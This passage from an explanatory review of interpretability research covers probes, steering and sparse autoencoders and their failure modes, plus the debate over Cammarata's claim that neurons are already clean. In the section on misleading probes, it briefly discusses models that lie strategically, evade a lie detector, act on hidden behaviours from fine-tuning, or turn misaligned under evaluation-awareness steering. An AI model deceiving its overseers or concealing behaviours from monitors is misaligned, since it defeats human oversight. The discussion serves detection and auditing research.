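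It now recommends starting from a *proxy task*, a measurable task on current models where success would count as progress towards a real safety goal. It also recommends trying prompting, probing and steering before anything more complicated. The team still welcomes open-ended exploration, but suggests limiting it to a fixed period, often two weeks, and then checking whether the findings help with some task. Auditing games qualify as proxy tasks, so the policy still allows research on discovery.

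One reader objected in the comments that nobody can predict the use of the most important breakthroughs. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and that a two-week limit would not have helped. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Historical examples don't settle this, because we mostly remember the open-ended projects that succeeded.

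The DeepMind team says that the objection might be right and that its members disagree about how much basic science to do. Its defence is about what the next researcher to join the field should work on. Because many people find curiosity-driven work attractive, the team expects that the field already has too much of it, but wants reverse engineering to continue as one bet among many.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the two kinds of work can't coexist so easily. Interpretability research requires effort that prompting doesn't, yet reviewers compare its results with those of prompting. Projects survive if they win this comparison, whether or not they have explained anything. If that is right, work on proxy tasks will gradually replace research whose value lies in understanding, even if nobody intends this.

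Anthropic has kept more of the original ambition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called finding out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance" and praised Olah's attempt to understand all the pieces of a network. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included a new kind of SAE and called SAEs a valuable tool, although the researchers asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

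The DeepMind team nevertheless describes Lindsey's approach at Anthropic as fairly similar to its own, with a different emphasis. Lindsey's team starts from a question or a strange behaviour and tries SAE latents, probes, steering and prefilling until it understands what is happening. It uses objective tasks mainly to check the answer at the end, and worries that focusing on them earlier would get in the way. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's team has been unusually successful, but doubts that most researchers would do as well with so few constraints.

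Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues for understanding everything in a network in his October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes at length. He argues that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had believed, and that each one understood makes its neighbours easier to understand, as in a crossword. He considers "deception" a useful place to start, but thinks deceptive behaviour probably has smaller building blocks that nobody will discover without looking. It may therefore be easier to map the whole network and then locate deception on the map than to extract one vague concept from many unexplained neurons.

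This directly challenges the shortcut, but it does not defend SAEs, since Cammarata wants to study the neurons as they are. In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) had one main job. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Nanda replied, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and does not significantly change the outlook for interpretability. The unexplained poles also matter more for Cammarata's purpose than their small share suggests. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 2 percent of them is 40,000, more than enough to hold a behaviour that a safety guarantee would have to rule out.

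### Mistaking a probe for understanding

There is good evidence that a successful probe can mislead the people who built it. The profession classifier looked excellent until the researchers tested it on male nurses and female professors. The DeepMind team describes a hypothetical lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. If its users stopped looking for other signs, they would be worse off than people with no detector.

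The same mistake can affect steering. The DeepMind team doesn't think the misaligned behaviour in the evaluation-awareness case was a side effect of the vector, but considers it important to check. A single name can also cover several different behaviours. If Cammarata is right about deception, a probe that works on bluffing in a card game might miss flattery or a concealed motive. A researcher could test this by training the probe on one kind of deception and testing it on the others.

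Better controls and more varied test data catch many of these mistakes with much less effort than separating the features, which also introduces its own errors, as in the case of the living-room latent. No one knows how often a misleading probe has led to a bad decision about a real model.

### Spending too little on basic science

The evidence for this harm is much weaker. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering networks. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, said interpretability as a whole had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. These figures are strong evidence that researchers do this work, but they don't show whether enough do, because that depends on what another hundred would discover.

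DeepMind's team believes that most of the field still prefers curiosity-driven science to practical tasks, but says that this is hard to judge and that what people discuss may differ from what they do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns of a plausible way for basic research to lose out, but confirming it would require evidence from hiring, funding or published work.

The history of SAEs supports both sides. Researchers worked on them for years, and SAEs often did worse than logistic regression when the concept had a name. But the same work produced the tools behind the findings about planning and about what models know. The DeepMind team advises anyone who already has a trained transcoder to treat it as a standard tool. Whether a method counts as simple therefore depends on what earlier researchers built, often before they could show that it was useful. A laboratory that works only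 on today's proxy tasks can keep using these tools for years, so its results might look good long after it has stopped producing new tools.

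## Can superposition be resolved, and how much of it is there?

The objections to the shortcut matter most if researchers could separate a model's features with more effort. On artificial data, where researchers know the true features, an SAE can find nearly all of them, but only with the right settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and co-authors (2026) with 128 known features. SAEs that kept 20 latents active per input recovered 98.4 percent of the features, while SAEs that kept 50 active recovered only 23.4 percent. Researchers don't know the right setting for a language model because they don't know how many features are present on a token of real text.

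### How one latent can absorb another

Some sets of latents reconstruct the activations as well as the model's true features would, but at a lower sparsity penalty.

Suppose a model has perpendicular features for "animal", along (1, 0), and "dog", along (0, 1). A text about a dog is also about an animal, so its activation is (1, 1), while a text about a cat has the activation (1, 0). An SAE whose latents match the two features must use both at strength 1 to reconstruct the dog text. If the sparsity penalty is the sum of the strengths, the penalty for the dog text is 2.

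If the dog latent instead points along (1, 1)/√2, it reconstructs the dog text by itself at strength √2, or about 1.41, so the animal latent can stay at zero.

| Text | Activation | Animal and dog latents that match the features | Penalty | Animal and dog latents after the change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about a cat | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| about a dog | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

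The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the penalty on dog texts falls by 29 percent. An ordinary SAE can compute the new strengths. For an activation (h₁, h₂), the animal latent has strength ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and the dog latent has strength √2·ReLU(h₂).

Researchers call this *absorption*. The animal latent now fails to activate on any text about dogs, and its label would not reveal the gap, because all the texts that do activate it are about animals. A linear probe along (1, 0) still gives 1 on both texts.

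*Splitting* spreads one concept over several latents. An SAE with more latents could lower its penalty further by using one for terriers, one for poodles and so on, each of which also carries the dog and animal directions. Eventually no single latent represents dogs. The concepts an SAE finds therefore depend on how many latents the researcher gave it, and nobody knows which number is right. Lamsiyah and colleagues list designs that might help, such as SAEs that learn latents at several nested sizes or use gates to connect specific latents to general ones.

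The two features in this example are perpendicular, so there is no superposition to resolve. The SAE goes wrong because one feature implies the other. Even if language models contained little superposition, SAEs could still misdescribe their features.

### Latents that change from run to run

Training the same SAE twice, from different random starting weights, gives different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30 percent of latents recurred between runs on Llama 3 8B. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the latents the model depends on most were less likely to recur than others. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions got worse when they set each one to zero, and counted a latent as recurring if another run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, 47 of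 the 50 most important latents did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

They trace this to *massive activations*, a few extremely large values that language models produce at certain tokens. In the middle layers of the models they tested, these values put between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. If the direction is (1, 0), for example, the SAE can use one latent along (1, 0) at strength 1, two latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) at strength 0.625 each, or two along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) at about 0.83 each. In both pairs, the second coordinates cancel. If the SAE limits only the *number* of active latents, and allows two, training doesn't favour any of these solutions, so each run can end with a different one.

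The example also shows why such latents look important. Setting the first latent of the (0.8, ±0.6) pair to zero leaves (0.5, −0.375). The second coordinate should be zero, but the first latent no longer cancels the second latent's −0.375. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan found that errors of this kind accounted for 88 to 100 percent of the harm from removing an important latent.

A penalty on total strength can fix this failure because it favours the single latent, which has a strength of 1, over the other two solutions, which have strengths of 1.25 and 1.67. Adding this penalty to the GPT-2 SAE raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which raised the share to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models. But across all latents, the share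 stayed between 44 and 68 percent.

Their SAEs were small, and Gemma 2, the model family in many of the earlier comparisons, was barely affected. Disagreement between runs also doesn't prove that any particular latent is wrong, since two SAEs could each find a different part of a much longer true list of features. But it does mean researchers can't treat the latents from one run as the whole list.

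### What SAEs leave out

Massive activations can also make reconstructions look better than they are. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance in the activations. However, about 99.9 percent of that variance lay along the dominant direction, which the SAE reconstructed almost perfectly. It left 33 percent of the variance in all other directions unexplained, and that share ranged from 12 to 33 percent across the models they tested.

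The part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct affects the model's predictions. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimates that replacing one layer's activations with a leading SAE's reconstructions usually makes a model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate extrapolates from scaling laws and is undated, so newer SAEs may do better. Delisle and Tan also cite Engels and co-authors (2025), who used a linear map to predict much of the reconstruction error from the original activations, so the error is not just random noise.

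### High scores from nearly random directions

Researchers have no list of true features to check SAEs against, so they evaluate them indirectly. For example, they test how well a written description of a latent predicts when it is active, or how the output changes when they edit the activation along the latent's direction. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which Korznikov and co-authors (2026) kept SAE directions very near their random starting points. These constrained SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations.

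Random directions are very unlikely to be near a model's own features. If an SAE has 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with it. An SAE direction that stays near its random starting point therefore can't match the feature, however well the SAE scores.

One possible explanation is that the first half of an SAE determines when a latent is active, while the second half holds its direction. If the first half can still learn, a latent could respond reliably to dogs, and so score well on a test of its description, even though its direction has little to do with the model's dog feature.

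The result covers several evaluations, not all possible ones, so it doesn't show that training achieves nothing. In a related control, Heap and co-authors (2026) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and in several settings the average scores were similar to those for trained models. Yet some latents from the trained models clearly reflected something the model had learned. These controls therefore give more reason to doubt the average scores than to doubt every latent. A researcher who wants to rely on a particular latent needs evidence about that latent, just as with a probe.

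### Features that need more than one direction

Some features, like the earlier circle of weekdays, may not fit a single direction at all, which is a problem for probes and steering vectors as well as SAEs. Suppose a model places the days evenly around a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0). A readout along Monday's direction gives these values:

| Day | Readout along Monday's direction |
|---|---|
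| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A probe with a threshold of 0.8 detects Monday perfectly. But the same readout can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, so identifying the day requires a second direction. An SAE could give each day its own latent, but the list of latents would not show that the days form a cycle.

Steering is harder, because moving every day forward by three requires a rotation, and adding a fixed vector can't do that. The vector from Monday to Thursday is about (−1.90, 0.43), and adding it to Monday gives exactly Thursday. If it worked from every starting day, adding it to Tuesday would give Friday. Instead it gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is closest in direction to Thursday and 1.76 times as far from the centre as any real day.

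Weak steering can fail too. An activation steered halfway from Monday to Thursday is less than a quarter as far from the centre as a real day's activation, and it may not represent any day. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* reports a similar failure in a model of a car on a hill. When the activation was moved in a straight line from one car position to another, it passed through regions where the model's output was garbled. Some lines crossed the activation for a third position, and the car appeared to jump there.

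When a model represents the days of the week as a circle, it is also harder to say how much superposition the model has. If each day is a feature, the model stores seven overlapping features in two dimensions, which is superposition, but if "day of the week" is one feature that takes two dimensions, there is none. The activations are the same either way, so any estimate of the amount of superposition depends partly on what the researcher counts as a feature.

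### The older evidence from neurons

Much of the case for superposition in trained models came from polysemantic neurons. In language models, researchers usually study the neurons of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block inside each layer that computes several thousand numbers from the current activation and uses them to update that activation.

Gurnee and co-authors (2023) trained probes on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, limiting each probe to a few neurons. They found stronger evidence for superposition in some layers than in others. In the early layers, they found neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases, although a few neurons together could identify a phrase such as "social security". In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to one concept, such as French text.

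In the same year, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of these explanations, or 1.7 percent, captured more than half the variation in their neuron's responses. The rest of the neurons could combine unrelated features, but it could also be that GPT-4 explained them poorly or that each has a single role that is hard to put into words.

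### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project, now thinks the explanations were largely to blame. In his essay of 15 October 2026, he argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped produce.

The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

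His alternative to superposition is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that develop from earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might call the neuron polysemantic.

The two theories make different predictions about small models. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones had neurons for broader concepts instead, such as one for many kinds of car. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he judged 99 to 100 percent of them easily interpretable.

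Cammarata also withdraws what he considers the only published example of a circuit for superposition. In that example, InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature across a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He says no later neuron reads that combination.

The evidence is less developed for language models. The Qwen3-32B audit found one main function for about 90 percent of neuron poles. An audit of GPT-2 XL, reported by Hindustan Times, found one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error for the GPT-2 XL figure is only about four percentage points, but the choice of what counts as one meaning could matter much more. Cammarata says the Qwen figure depends on how many weak responses he includes and on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. He calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working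 hypothesis.

The jump from 1.7 percent to 70 percent in GPT-2 XL also compares two different measures. The old figure is the share of neurons whose explanations predicted at least half the variation in their responses, while the new one is the share of neurons with one main meaning. A neuron could easily pass the second test and fail the first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point about the jump from 1.7 to 90 percent, which also compares different models.

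Counting each pole separately can also hide superposition. If 90 percent of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have two clean poles, and those two may represent unrelated features. In the earlier toy example h = f₁ − f₂, one neuron stores two unrelated features with opposite signs. Each pole represents only one feature, so both poles would count as clean, although this is the simplest case of superposition.

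### Nanda's objections and the companion paper

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda called the work interesting but thought several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, as reported in *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

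Nanda's objection about examples is hard to settle by looking at more of them. People are good at finding a connection between two things when they expect one. With enough freedom, someone could probably invent a theme for a random mixture of texts. A description is more convincing if it predicts texts that its author has not seen.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), takes this approach with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a separate model used these to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text, which is an easy comparison because random text seldom contains anything close to the neuron's subject.

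Two other tests were harder. In one, agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the other, the team replaced neurons' strong responses with values simulated from the descriptions. These values undid 73 percent as much of the damage from switching the neurons off as the best possible simulation could have.

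Tigges and colleagues conclude that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the others, but that some neurons are polysemantic. This claim is more modest than the essay's title suggests. They define a neuron's role by what it does in the model's computation, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to a question about password cracking and to another about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, first for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and then for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Earlier studies that looked only at what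 activates a neuron may therefore have overstated polysemanticity.

Other methods give less clear-cut results. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's description into separate testable conditions and groups them by meaning. One version found about five groups per neuron on average in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, because one main role can include several groups of texts, but the count depends heavily on the definition.

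Even if each neuron is readable, there could be too many to follow. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron responses in the experts chosen for each token and increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a short, pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed was about 20 times higher because the largest model has far more neurons. This makes Nanda's worry about dangerous combinations of harmless neurons more serious as models grow, even if every neuron has a clear description.

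There is also evidence that interference between features is not arbitrary. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) looked for unexpected interference that two small language models had in common. It reports that interventions based on these shared patterns changed the behaviour of larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, in predictable ways. The patterns should not have transferred if each model packed its features at random. This result fits Cammarata's view that what shares a neuron is seldom arbitrary, but it is also evidence that overlap between apparently unrelated features affects what trained models do.

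### Why clean neurons would not rule out superposition

Most probes and steering vectors use the *residual stream* rather than MLP neurons. The residual stream is the vector that the model passes from layer to layer for each token. An MLP computes its neurons' values from this vector, then adds a fixed vector to the stream for each neuron, multiplied by that neuron's value.

Neurons that each represent a single feature can still write overlapping features into the residual stream. Suppose an MLP has three such neurons and the residual stream has only two dimensions. The neurons' output vectors could form the triangle described earlier. Someone inspecting the neurons would find that each represents one feature, but a readout along any of the three directions would include interference from the other two.

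Real models have the same shortage of dimensions. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, but its residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions. If 70 percent of the neurons have one main meaning, that makes about 215,000 neurons, too many for their output vectors to all be perpendicular. Many of them may write the same concept, but to avoid overlap entirely they would have to share at most 1,600 concepts, an average of at least 134 neurons per concept.

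This seems unlikely if neurons are as specific as Cammarata says. His examples include neurons for the Titanic and for the feeling of being proved right about a bargain. Neurons with narrower meanings add more distinct concepts to the residual stream, which makes those concepts harder to keep apart. His evidence against superposition in neurons may therefore suggest that it occurs in the residual stream.

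A defender of the essay could reply that the Titanic is not a basic feature. Its direction might be a sum of directions for ships, disasters and films, in which case it overlaps with the directions for other ships because they share a component. The number of basic features could then be smaller than the number of dimensions. Testing this requires knowing the basic features, which SAEs do not reliably recover, so nobody can yet say how much superposition the residual stream of a language model contains.

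### What each answer would mean for the shortcut

For detection, it hardly matters how much superposition there is or whether it can be resolved, because researchers can measure a probe's error directly on labelled test data, whatever causes it. Readable neurons don't replace probes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used no labels when choosing neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

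Steering has more to gain. In the same study, the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream worked about as well as trained steering methods, and they are already in the model. If their descriptions are reliable, a researcher could compare a new steering vector with all of them to see which other concepts it is likely to change. This would partly answer the objection that users of the shortcut have no list to check a direction against, and it would not require training an SAE. Steering would still have side effects, because the vectors would still overlap. Even without superposition, contaminated contrast data and curved features would cause problems.

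This matters most for understanding models. If most neurons are readable, researchers can investigate whether the model uses a probe's direction by finding the neurons that write to it and read from it. They can also look for concepts that nobody has named, a search that someone relying only on probes would give up. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do, and used them to trace how the model produces an answer.

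If the critics are right and many neurons combine unrelated features, that search is much less reliable, and SAEs are not yet a dependable replacement. Researchers would then lose less by taking the shortcut, because no available method could give them the full list of features. But they would also have no good way to find out what their probes had missed.
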